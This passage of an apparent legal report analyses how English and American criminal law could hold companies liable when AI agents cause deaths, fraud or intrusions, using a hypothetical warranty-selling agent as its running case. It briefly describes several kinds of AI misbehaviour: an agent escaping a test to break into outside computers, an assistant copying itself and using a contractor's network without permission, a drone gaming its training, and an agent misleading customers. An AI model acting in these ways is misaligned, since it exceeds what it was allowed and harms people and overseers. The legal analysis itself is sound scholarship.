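The Commission could answer that, according to the Act's preamble, developers of systemic-risk models should manage risks throughout a model's life. In guidelines of 2025, the Commission took the view that this life begins with the main training run and includes later versions. If the agent ran on a version of a model already on sale, the developer would have difficulty separating the test from its existing duties. The Commission could also argue that the pre-market exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that an agent that reaches outside computers is no longer confined to a laboratory. This argument is weaker, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside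 a simulated environment, which hardly describes an escape.

The exemption is therefore strongest for a new model that the developer has never sold. It could give developers a reason to keep their most capable agents in-house, where the agents may still have access to the internet. The Act requires exempt research to comply with other EU law, and it does not displace national criminal law. A prosecutor could bring a hacking charge over a break-in during a test, but would have to prove human intent, which the Commission does not need to prove for a fine.

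## 2007 to 2025: offences of failing to prevent

After the Southall ruling, English prosecutors could not convict a train company of manslaughter unless they found an individual manager who was grossly negligent. Parliament responded with offences that depend on how an organisation is run. The first, in 2007, covers deaths. Under later offences covering bribery, tax evasion and fraud, a company is guilty if someone working for it commits the crime, unless the company can show that it had a good system for preventing such crimes.

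### Deaths caused by bad management

Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the person who died. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct "falls far below" what could reasonably be expected of it. Its senior management must also have played a substantial part in the breach. Senior management means people with significant roles in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, so it can include the manager of a large region.

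Prosecutors can add together the failings of several people and do not have to find a guilty individual, according to *Corporate Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for its lawyers. The senior managers' share has to be more than trivial but need not be gross by itself. The organisation is not guilty if all the failings were at a junior level. The argument that small failures can add up to a gross one, which failed in the Southall case, can succeed under the Act.

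Prosecutors have used the Act less than the government expected. The Home Office predicted 10 to 13 extra prosecutions a year, but the Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 between 2011 and 2023, of which 29 ended in conviction. That conviction rate is still higher than under the old law. Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, counts 30 earlier prosecutions, of which only eight ended in conviction, all of small companies.

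Many critics blame the low numbers on the senior-management requirement, because the larger a company is, the harder it is to show that any one manager runs a "substantial part" of it. Two parliamentary committees gave the example of a death caused by a failure at a very senior level in a factory. A company with one factory would be liable, but a company with ten might not be. Roper thinks the complicated enforcement system better explains the low numbers.

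### When an AI agent causes the death

The Act suits AI agents better than most of the older rules because it does not require proof that a human committed a crime. The duties of care it lists include those owed when supplying goods or services and when using any "plant, vehicle or other thing", a phrase broad enough to cover software-controlled machinery.

If an agent running railway signals caused a crash and many people shared the blame, the company would have escaped conviction under the Southall ruling, but a jury could now convict it. Suppose testers had reported that the agent sometimes ignored one type of alarm, control-room staff had stopped checking its decisions, and the directors had approved the system without asking for the test results. The jury can consider all these failings together, and the directors' approval is senior management's part in them. That part is also easier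 to prove than it would be for a mistake by local staff, because the decision to use one agent across the whole network plainly affects a substantial part of the company's activities.

Whether anyone could have predicted what the agent did would be relevant to how bad the company's failings were, but prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone foresaw a risk of death. English courts may treat another person's free and informed choice as breaking the link between a breach and a death, but an agent is not a person, so its independence does not help the company much on causation.

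The case is harder if the victim's own decision comes between the developer's breach and the death. If someone dies by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, the judge must first decide whether the developer owed that user a duty of care. The jury must then be sure that, without the developer's breach, the user would not have died when they did. The defence would argue that the user's choice was the real cause, though a court might not regard a person in a mental health crisis as choosing freely. The Act would apply even to a foreign developer if the fatal harm occurred in the UK.

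The Act gives companies a good reason to test their agents. According to the official *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes*, a company is not liable if it had reasonable safeguards and a death occurred anyway. Directors might protect the company under *Tesco* by not asking for test results, but under the Act their failure to ask can be part of the breach. Ignoring a known danger is worse. In 2022 a court fined the animal-feed company Greenfeeds £2 million after two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed. The judge found that it had "simply ignored" repeated warnings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026).

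Prosecutors can also bring a charge that is easier to prove under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect staff and the public from risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Creating the risk is enough for the offence, and the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A warehouse firm whose agent sends forklift trucks along a pedestrian walkway could be guilty even if no one is hurt. Neither Act covers the harm to the warranty firm's customers, who lost only money.

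### Bribery and tax evasion

Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 extended the idea to economic crime. A company commits an offence if an associated person bribes someone to win business or some other advantage for it. Associated persons are those who perform services for the company, such as employees, agents and subsidiaries. Junior staff can therefore make a company guilty, as under respondeat superior, but the company has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. The American court refused the Portland hotel company a compliance defence of this kind.

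The Criminal Finances Act 2017 created similar offences for tax evasion. A company is liable only if a taxpayer commits the crime of evading tax and a person associated with the company commits a crime by deliberately helping. The company need not have benefited, and it has a defence if it had "reasonable" procedures.

Sweett Group, a British construction consultancy, became the first company convicted under section 7 when it pleaded guilty in December 2015. One of its subsidiaries had made corrupt payments to win work on a hotel in Abu Dhabi. Sweett paid £2.25 million in fines and confiscated profits.

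In 2018 a jury considered the adequate-procedures defence for the first time. Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, had paid £10,000 in bribes to win two contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the payments, stopped another and reported them to the police. The firm argued that its ordinary payment checks and general policy on honesty were enough for a small business in an open-plan office. The jury convicted it. By then the firm was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

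Some companies feared that a court would judge their procedures inadequate simply because they had failed to stop a bribe. The Skansen verdict is weak evidence for this fear, since the firm had no specific anti-bribery policy. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 praised section 7 but wanted the official guidance to make clear that "adequate" means no more than reasonable in all the circumstances.

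Most of the large cases have ended in a settlement. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) signed Britain's first deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) in 2015 with Standard Bank, for failing to prevent bribery. Later agreements with Rolls-Royce and Airbus were worth hundreds of millions of pounds. A UK judge must approve each agreement in open court as fair and in the interests of justice.

The latest agreement, described in the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures £10m from British defence supplier*, is with Ultra Electronics, whose staff and agents had pursued public contracts in Oman and Algeria. In May 2026 Ultra agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs. HSF Kramer's *Ultra Electronics DPA* explains that Ultra's anti-bribery policies were generic and that staff could easily get round the controls. The company had no formal process for assessing bribery risks, and because its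 policies wrongly classed some countries as low-risk, its Algerian agents escaped stricter checks. A company that gave an AI agent the wrong risk rating and therefore skipped its own tests would be in much the same position.

Ultra settled on facts that no individual had admitted, and the SFO charged nobody. Hilliard (2026), in *Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings*, stressed that the court had made no findings against any individual. The company and the SFO had only agreed that it was proper to infer that the payments were corrupt. In an AI case, a company that wanted to settle could also concede that an employee had been dishonest, even if a jury might have doubted it. These offences could therefore reach more AI cases through settlements than through trials.

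Two trials due in 2027 may clarify the law. The SFO has charged United Insurance Brokers over bribes that intermediaries allegedly paid to officials in Ecuador. The trial is due in June 2027, according to MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*. Prosecutors first used the tax offences almost eight years after they came into force, against the accountants Bennett Verby. That trial is provisionally due in September 2027, according to White & Case's *The paper tiger finally roars* (2025).

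### The fraud offence, element by element

Section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created the offence of failure to prevent fraud, which came into force on September 1, 2025.

First, the company must be a large organisation, meaning that in the financial year before the fraud it met at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. A parent company's figures include its whole group. A start-up with 150 staff, little revenue and £400 million in the bank meets only one condition, so it is exempt however capable its agents are. Replacing staff with agents can also help a company stay below the employee threshold. Ministers can change or abolish these thresholds without a new Act.

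Second, an associated person must have been involved. The term means much the same as it does under the Bribery Act. The Home Office's guidance excludes those who provide services to the company rather than on its behalf, such as its outside lawyers. A firm that sells the company a chatbot would probably be excluded for the same reason, but a call centre that sells warranties in the company's name would not.

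Third, that person must have committed a base offence on the Act's list, or helped someone else commit one. The list includes fraud by false representation, false accounting and fraudulent trading. Prosecutors do not have to charge the fraudster, but they must prove the fraud beyond reasonable doubt. A foreign company can be liable if the fraud is connected to the UK, for example because the victims are there.

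Computer hacking is not on the list of offences that section 199 covers. Ministers can add offences, but only those that involve dishonesty, resemble the ones already listed or concern money laundering. Unauthorised access to a computer does not require dishonesty, so ministers probably could not add it. Section 199 would therefore not apply if a developer's agent broke into another company's server, even on an employee's orders, unless the employee also committed fraud.

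Fourth, the fraudster must have intended to benefit the company, or a client the fraudster served on the company's behalf. The benefit can be indirect and need not materialise. A company is not guilty of failing to prevent a fraud meant to benefit its client if the company was a victim of that fraud. This partly addresses Thomas's complaint that a company can be convicted under American law of a fraud in which it was the victim.

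If the prosecution proves all four, the company is guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its fraud-prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances or that it was reasonable to have none. The fine is unlimited, but the company may be able to negotiate a DPA.

The Home Office's guidance sets out six principles for preventing fraud, which EMM Legal's *Failure to prevent fraud* summarises. Senior managers should be committed to prevention. The company should assess its fraud risks, adopt procedures in proportion to them, check the people it employs or works with, train its staff, and keep monitoring and reviewing the whole system. Following the guidance does not guarantee an acquittal, and a company can depart from it if its own approach is reasonable. Written policies alone offer little defence. According to SFO guidance quoted by CMS, the SFO will "get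 behind the pronouncements" and examine how staff actually behave.

A year after the offence came into force, Clifford Chance knew of no publicised case (*Failure to prevent fraud*, 2026). In response to a freedom-of-information request, the SFO had refused to confirm or deny whether it had opened any investigation. The lack of cases is weak evidence about the offence, because the offence covers only frauds committed since September 2025 and an investigation can take years (the Ultra investigation took eight).

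### Only a person can commit the fraud

Software cannot commit a base offence, because in law it is not a person and cannot be dishonest. An AI agent's false statements therefore do not make a company guilty under section 199 unless an associated person used the agent to deceive, or dishonestly approved what it wrote. Helping with a fraud is also a base offence, but only if someone else committed the fraud.

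WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A listed company uses AI to draft an announcement before its half-year results. The draft says a major project has become a profitable contract, although nobody has signed the contract. The finance director knows this but thinks a deal is highly likely, and approves the text to raise the share price, expecting to be able to blame the AI system if anyone questions the statement. The negotiations then collapse.

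WilmerHale considers the origin of the error largely irrelevant, because the company adopted the statement by releasing it. A court would first establish what the director knew or believed, then ask whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. Investigators would ask for the prompts to see whether the director had requested something upbeat. They would also ask what checks the director had skipped and what training the company had given on the limits of AI.

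The AI's role in this example is little different from that of a junior employee drafting the same text, because the director knew that the statement was premature. Prosecution would be harder if the director had believed that the contract was signed. WilmerHale suggests that an employee who understands that AI makes mistakes, and approves its text without checking, may know that the text "might be" misleading, which is all the knowledge the Fraud Act requires. But someone who knows that AI sometimes makes mistakes may not suspect a particular sentence, and a jury may see a failure to check as lazy rather than dishonest. WilmerHale itself says that AI only "marginally" increases the risk of a finding of dishonesty.

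Training managers in how AI goes wrong makes it harder for them to claim that they trusted it, so the base offence becomes easier to prove, but the training is also evidence that the company's procedures were reasonable. Keeping prompts and drafts can likewise help both the prosecution and the defence. A company that does both thoroughly should still be better off, because it can rely on its procedures as a defence even if the employee is guilty.

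WilmerHale advises companies to have someone check AI-drafted statements before release, which should reduce the number of false ones. But the reviewer is also the person most likely to commit a base offence. If an agent sends its messages directly to customers, no reviewer can dishonestly approve them, and the only likely offenders are the people who launched the agent or kept it running. A company may therefore lower its criminal risk by removing human review, provided nobody there knows enough to be dishonest.

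For the defence, the Act defines prevention procedures as those designed to stop associated persons from committing fraud. Tests of an agent's accuracy fit that definition only indirectly, for example if they stop a manager from launching an agent that the manager knows to be misleading. A company with poor tests still needs no defence if no associated person commits fraud.

### The warranty firm and section 199

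The warranty firm is a large organisation because it has 900 staff and a turnover of £200 million. C, the head of sales, is an employee who launched the agent to win sales for the firm. The unresolved element of the offence is whether C committed fraud.

The obstacles are the same as in a prosecution of C alone. The prosecution would have to prove that C was dishonest, which depends on how C responded to the warning. It would also have to prove that the software's statements were C's own. It could argue that C made them by using the agent, which is a plausible but new argument.

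If the prosecution could prove C's fraud, the firm could be convicted of failing to prevent it. The *Tesco* rule would have protected the firm from liability for the fraud itself, because C was not a director. The firm would have to show that its procedures were reasonable when C committed the fraud, which would be difficult. It had tested the agent, but launched it even though A found false statements in 3% of test chats. B knew that human review was off, and the agent went on selling without it. These facts would matter to the defence even if A and B had never spoken, because they show how the firm's system worked. But they could not help to prove the fraud, because A's and B's knowledge cannot be added to C's.

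If the firm had instead required C to obtain the test results and the approval of someone outside sales, and C had forged both, the firm would have a good chance of acquittal, although the same 4,000 customers would have lost the same £1.2 million. Arlen and Kraakman would object that the firm pays no fine for the harm that its precautions failed to prevent.

Employees who learn of the problem after the launch are harder to fit into the offence. If B discovered halfway through that the agent was misleading customers, and left the review off to protect sales, B might be guilty of fraud over the roughly 2,000 customers who bought afterwards. The firm would then be liable for failing to prevent that fraud. But a complaints clerk who noticed the pattern and said nothing would probably have committed no crime, since the clerk neither made the statements nor controlled the agent. Monitoring therefore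 exposes the firm to liability only if someone who controls the agent sees the results and dishonestly lets it continue. Monitoring is also the firm's best evidence of reasonable procedures, so a firm that monitors its agent and acts on the results is better placed under section 199. But a firm that never monitors its agent faces little risk unless it has a dishonest employee.

### Self-driving vehicles and money laundering

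Legislators can avoid the need for a base offence by giving the company its own duty and making it a crime to breach it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for information about the safety of self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives itself. That company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives it false or misleading safety information. It has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

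The Act does not make the company guilty of dangerous driving when its software drives badly, and it gives the person in the driving seat immunity for the way the vehicle drove itself. Regulators can instead fine the company, require it to make changes or withdraw its authorisation. Parliament therefore accepted a gap in criminal liability for the driving itself and reserved the criminal law for companies that mislead their regulator. A company that hid a fault it found in testing would be guilty, but it could avoid finding the fault by never running the test, so the rule works only if the regulator demands enough testing before it authorises a vehicle.

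American law goes further for banks, which must run a programme to prevent money laundering. The programme must include internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. Wilfully failing to maintain the programme is a crime in itself.

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to break this rule, to file inaccurate cash reports and to launder money. The bank and its US parent agreed to pay the Justice Department about $1.8 billion, as part of settlements totalling about $3 billion with several authorities. According to the department, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Its automated monitoring system had hardly changed since 2014, and executives kept the budget flat even though they knew of serious weaknesses. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through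 its accounts with the help of some employees.

The case centred on the bank's neglect of its monitoring. On that charge, prosecutors did not need to show that any particular customer had laundered money, only that the bank had knowingly kept an inadequate programme. The same standard would apply if a bank gave the monitoring to an AI agent that gradually stopped flagging suspicious payments. The bank would not be acting wilfully if nobody had discovered the fault, but it would be exposed to prosecution once responsible staff knew of the fault and left it alone. A bank that avoided testing to stay ignorant would breach the same duty, because the required programme includes independent testing.

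No comparable American statute requires companies in general to run a programme for supervising AI agents, so the warranty firm could not face such a charge. Banks have had to accept the duty partly because they need a licence to operate, and regulators examine their programmes regularly. TD's monitoring failures still lasted for years.

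## 2018 to 2026: the first automated-system cases and the proposals they prompted

American banks can commit a crime by wilfully running a poor monitoring programme, but no similar federal offence covers companies that test self-driving cars. When cars operated by Uber and Cruise hurt people, prosecutors therefore had to look for a more ordinary crime. A self-driving car counts as an AI agent in this report because it steers and brakes towards a destination without anyone approving each move.

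### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The car was travelling at about 45 mph. At that speed it would cover about 110 metres in that time, roughly twice the distance an alert driver needs to react and stop.

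Uber had left emergency braking to the operator. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had disabled the car's automated braking to reduce the risk of "erratic behavior". Video showed Vasquez looking down towards a phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

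Yavapai County prosecutors reviewed the case because the local county had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, as Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) points out.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the court imposed three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The offence may become a misdemeanour if Vasquez completes the probation, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

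Without Polk's reasons, the decision shows little about the law. The NTSB's findings resemble the facts of the Southall train crash, and under the UK's 2007 manslaughter Act a jury could have weighed Uber's failings together if senior management had played a substantial part in them. In Arizona the only defendant was the operator, who had no say in how the car braked. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

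### Cruise's crash report

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what followed. Cruise employees briefed the regulator by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video of the crash, but the part showing the dragging did not play because of a technical fault. The written report Cruise submitted that afternoon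 also omitted the dragging, although the regulator had specifically asked for details of what happened after the impact. Cruise sent the full video the same day but never corrected the report.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given the regulator a false record with intent to influence the investigation. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, it had to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year. Prosecutors took into account that Cruise had investigated itself and published the findings, shared some privileged documents, and no longer employed the people it held responsible. The Associated Press reported that Cruise also agreed to pay the regulator a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

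Vasquez was charged over her failure to watch the road, and Cruise over its staff's misleading account of a crash. Nobody in either case was charged over the software's decisions. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, especially as neither company went to trial. The driving in San Francisco may also not have been a crime, since another driver caused the first collision.

Cruise had no operator in the car who could be at fault, so its criminal exposure depended on whether it told the regulator the truth. That gave it a strong reason to report honestly, but the criminal law did much less to make either company test its cars more carefully. California's regulators had more influence over testing, because they could take away Cruise's permission to run driverless cars, and did.

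### Punishing the machine

Since neither case led to a charge over the machine's own behaviour, one response would be to charge the machine, an idea Abbott and Sarch weighed in their work on "Hard AI Crimes". A conviction could express society's condemnation on behalf of the victims. The owner of a valuable system would also have a reason to be careful with it if a court could order its destruction.

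The main objection to convicting an AI system is that it has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch reply that courts already convict companies, which have no minds either. They suggest that the law could "deem" some AI systems to have the functional equivalent of reasoning that shows disregard for other people. They still advise against convicting machines for now, because wider civil liability and modest new offences for people would achieve most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks.

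Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, rejects the comparison between robots and companies. A company takes decisions through its managers, and a conviction can lead them to compensate victims and change how the company operates. Engineers can reprogram a robot, but the robot cannot connect a penalty with something it did earlier. Weigend notes that a fairly large share of the public likes the idea of punishing robots, even though many of them realise it would not serve the usual purposes of punishment.

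A more practical argument for penalties is that they could deter AI agents, whether or not the agents can be blamed. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that because AI agents pursue goals, a capable agent will avoid harmful conduct if the penalty would set back its goal more than the conduct would advance it. But the penalty has to fall on the agent that caused the harm, which can be very difficult to identify.

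Their example is set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built by other companies. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company accepts that its agent approved the connection.

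Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs both to connect each action to a responsible human and to divide agents into stable units that it can reward or punish. They propose "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI agents would run. Each corporation would have a digital certificate, and an agent would have to present it to make a contract or spend money on the corporation's behalf. This might work well for business dealings, because the other side can insist on seeing the certificate. It would help less with hacking, since an agent can break into a computer without identifying itself.

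In its 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission also raised the "potentially radical" option of giving AI legal personality. The Commission thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify it, but that fast progress made the question worth discussing now.

### Software as part of the company's mind

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would change what counts as the company rather than prosecute the machine. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, he argues that respondeat superior encourages companies to automate too early because it does not cover what their software does. Safe software takes years to build and test, and a careful company releases it in stages, but a company that skips this work still avoids the legal risk of employing people.

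Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, applies the "extended mind thesis" from philosophy to companies. According to this thesis, a person's mind includes outside aids that do enough of its work, such as a card index used for remembering or a calculator used for working things out. Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing the information on its servers and as intending the decisions its automated systems reach.

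Diamantis's theory would change the outcome of the Law Commission's case about unread AI messages to investors, where current law makes knowledge hard to prove. Under his theory, if the company's files describe the product correctly and its servers hold the false messages, the company knew both the truth and what it was telling investors, even though nobody had compared the two.

The difficulty is deciding when stored information counts as the company's knowledge. A bank's servers record every payment, so a broad version of the theory would treat the bank as knowing about all the money laundering that passes through it. Combining the contents of millions of files would also go much further than the pooling of employees' knowledge that Judge Tatel rejected in the SAIC case.

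The theory would have mixed effects on monitoring. A company that already counts as knowing what is in its agent's logs gains nothing by leaving them unread, so it may as well read them and fix any problems it finds. But it would also have a reason to keep fewer logs and run fewer tests. Legal duties to keep records and run tests would prevent this.

### Inferring fault from a pattern

Treating a decision as the company's own does not settle what state of mind lay behind it. Diamantis proposes that a company using software in place of employees should have the same state of mind, in law, as a company whose employees behaved in the same way. A court would look at what the company did over time and attribute to it the intent or knowledge that the court would infer if people had done the same things.

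Courts already reason this way about people. In the warranty example, an investigator could check whether the agent overstated the cover more often than it understated it. Roughly equal numbers would look like poor software, but if nearly all the mistakes made the warranty sound better, they would look like a sales technique. If the agent were equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of 20 mistakes in a row all favouring the firm would be about one in a million. Investigators could also check whether the agent made false statements mostly when a customer was hesitating over the price.

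The weakness of this inference is that it relies on what we know about people. A salesman whose mistakes always help him sell probably knows what he is doing, because people notice when they are lying and usually have a motive. A language model might produce the same pattern by overstating the cover because it tends to agree with customers, who hope to hear yes. A court that applied Diamantis's rule could therefore convict a company of deliberate fraud when neither its staff nor anything resembling a mind had decided to deceive anyone.

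Patterns also don't help prosecutors when something has happened only once, such as Herzberg's death or an agent's first break-in at another company. This matters less for crimes of negligence, where prosecutors can rely on how the company prepared. For computer intrusion, which requires intent, they would need other evidence.

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), offer evidence that could partly fill this gap. They asked an AI agent to build a small web server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked files, network conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never replaced the task with a different one and almost never repeated a command that had failed. Instead, it tried another route or stopped and explained the obstacle. It succeeded more often when all four problems occurred together than when the problems were mild, apparently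 because it then had to abandon its first plan completely.

Criminal courts often treat persistence despite obstacles as a sign of purpose, so Gervais and Nay see this as the kind of behaviour from which the law infers intent. A single break-in may involve hundreds of commands, so the log of one incident can show a pattern of an agent trying one way in after another. The experiment is limited, however, because fifty trials without a change of goal are consistent with a true rate of goal changes of up to about 6%. More importantly, a person had set the goal, so the agent's persistence shows what it was working towards but not whether the company behind it wanted or accepted the harm.

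Gervais and Nay would answer that the law has never treated intent simply as a fact about a person's state of mind. Courts also use it to decide when a promise is binding, how much blame a person deserves and which conduct needs stricter control. American statutes already recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" with no human review, and the decision to deploy the software supplies the intention to be bound. They argue that courts could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind the agent, without making the agent a legal person.

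The contract comparison works because a company that puts a sales agent on its website intends to be bound by the sales. It usually does not intend to deceive the customers, though. Contract law also protects people who relied on what they were told, whereas a criminal conviction blames the defendant. For criminal cases, Gervais and Nay themselves favour targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences. These depend on the human decision to deploy the agent, so no one has to decide whether the agent intended anything.

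### The algorithm as an employee

Diamantis's later work deals with whose software counts as part of a company. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) argues that the reasons for holding companies liable for their employees also apply to software, because a company controls what both do and benefits from it. On this view, an algorithm is like a person's hand, which does things on the person's behalf without being a separate agent.

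Control means the power to design the algorithm, switch it off, modify it or override its decisions. None of these powers is decisive alone, and a company can have them indirectly through enough influence over another company. Several companies may therefore control the same algorithm. A company with such powers can reduce the risk of harm by choosing training data carefully, testing before release, auditing afterwards and blocking forbidden actions while the software runs. The threat of liability is meant to make taking these precautions cheaper than omitting them.

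*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes that an algorithm should count as a company's employee if the company substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's harm, civil or criminal, exactly as if a human employee had caused it. Diamantis argues that control alone would cover too much. A social media company, for example, designs its platform and can change or close it at any time, but it should not automatically be guilty when a user steals somebody's identity there.

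Michigan took a small step in this direction with a 2016 amendment that, according to Weigend, makes an automated driving system the "driver" of a vehicle under traffic law. Extending the idea to crimes of intent would be much more ambitious, and Diamantis has acknowledged that such a rule is hard to design. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria that include good results for victims, a realistic prospect of adoption and respect for principles such as explainability, and finds that most available models fail them.

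### The warranty firm's software salesman

The warranty firm controlled its agent, because it could have switched the agent off, rewritten its instructions or turned human review back on. It also received £1.2 million from the misleading sales. The agent would therefore count as its employee.

If the firm had rented the agent from a developer, the developer might be an employer too, since it designed the agent and could withdraw it. That would depend on how much the developer benefited. At 10p per chat, it would have earned about £13,300 from all 133,000 chats. With a 10% commission, it would have earned £120,000 from the misleading sales alone, which looks much more like a substantial benefit.

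An American court would then apply respondeat superior, since selling warranties was the agent's job and the sales benefited the firm. To convict the firm, the court would have to infer an intent to deceive from the pattern of false statements, but it would not have to decide what C, the head of sales, had thought about the warning. Under existing law the firm would probably escape conviction.

The inference depends on what counts as one employee. If each chat starts a new copy of the agent with no memory of the others, then 4,000 copies each misled one customer, and no single copy shows a pattern. Diamantis's approach looks at the company's conduct as a whole, so it doesn't matter which copy misled which customer as long as they all acted for the same firm. The problem returns when agents from several companies act together, as in the story about the home network.

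A more serious objection is that respondeat superior gives no defence to a careful company. Suppose the firm had acted on A's test results, kept its human reviewers and cut the rate of false statements from 3% to 0.03%. About 40 customers would still have bought on false information. If the court inferred the same intent from those 40 chats, the firm would be as guilty as the Portland hotel company. Compliance credit might lower the fine, but the court would still have convicted the firm of fraud over errors it had done nearly everything to prevent.

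Weigend accepts the analogy with employees but would punish a company for its robot's harmful acts only if the company was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising the robot, and could have prevented the harm with proper care. Weigend compares the company to a dog owner. An owner can't predict everything a dog will do, but should keep it under control if they know it bites.

In one of Weigend's examples, engineers trained a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards the centre. Whenever it left, it shut down and someone carried it back, so it learned to fly out when it was near the edge. A careful operator might be surprised by the first such flight but should expect the next one.

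Under Weigend's limit, the careful firm would be acquitted, but the actual firm would be convicted because A had found the false statements before the launch and B knew that nobody was reviewing the chats. The firm could no longer benefit from its managers' failure to share what they knew, since the question would be whether the company took proper care. Weigend wants a separate statute for robots rather than relying on judges to stretch the existing rules. That seems right for fraud in particular, because a company that was only careless has not committed fraud as people normally understand it, and a lesser offence would describe its wrong more accurately.

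Treating AI agents as employees would have a different effect in England. The *Tesco* rule would still protect the firm from a fraud conviction, but the change would affect its liability for failing to prevent fraud. If Parliament provided that an AI agent could be an associated person and commit the base offence, the firm would have to prove that its procedures were reasonable. It would probably fail, though it would probably have succeeded if it had been careful. Parliament would also have to define dishonesty for a machine.

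### Reading a purpose from the system

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, has a theory called "systems intentionality" that avoids asking about the machine's state of mind. It treats a company's systems, policies and habitual practices as the way the company itself forms and carries out its purposes, not only as evidence of what its managers were thinking. A court can therefore find the company's intention in the system it adopted and the way it ran that system. Bant edited *The Culpable Corporate Mind* (2023), which includes a chapter by Diamantis on how to read a corporation's mind.

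Suppose a bank's billing software keeps charging customers for financial advice they no longer receive. The bank refunds those who complain but leaves the software unchanged. Even if nobody at the bank ever decided to cheat a particular customer, on Bant's theory a court could find that the bank intended to take the money, because its system is to refund those who complain and keep the other customers' money.

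In 2024 the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, looked closely at the enrolment system of Captain Cook College, a vocational training company, and ruled against the college. Students could pay for its courses with government loans, and the college recruited many of them through agents who earned commission. It had two safeguards against unsuitable enrolments. Staff phoned new students to check that they understood what they had signed up for, and the college withdrew inactive students before they became liable for the fees. In 2015 the college dropped both safeguards to improve its finances. Enrolments rose, and many people owed money for courses they never really started.

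The court upheld a finding that the college had behaved unconscionably. The case was civil, so it does not settle how prosecutors must prove a company's criminal intent, and managers at the college had known about the risks. But the wrong was running the enrolment system without its safeguards, regardless of what individual recruiters had said to students. That reasoning is close to Bant's, and the facts resemble those of the warranty firm, which had switched off human review of its sales chats.

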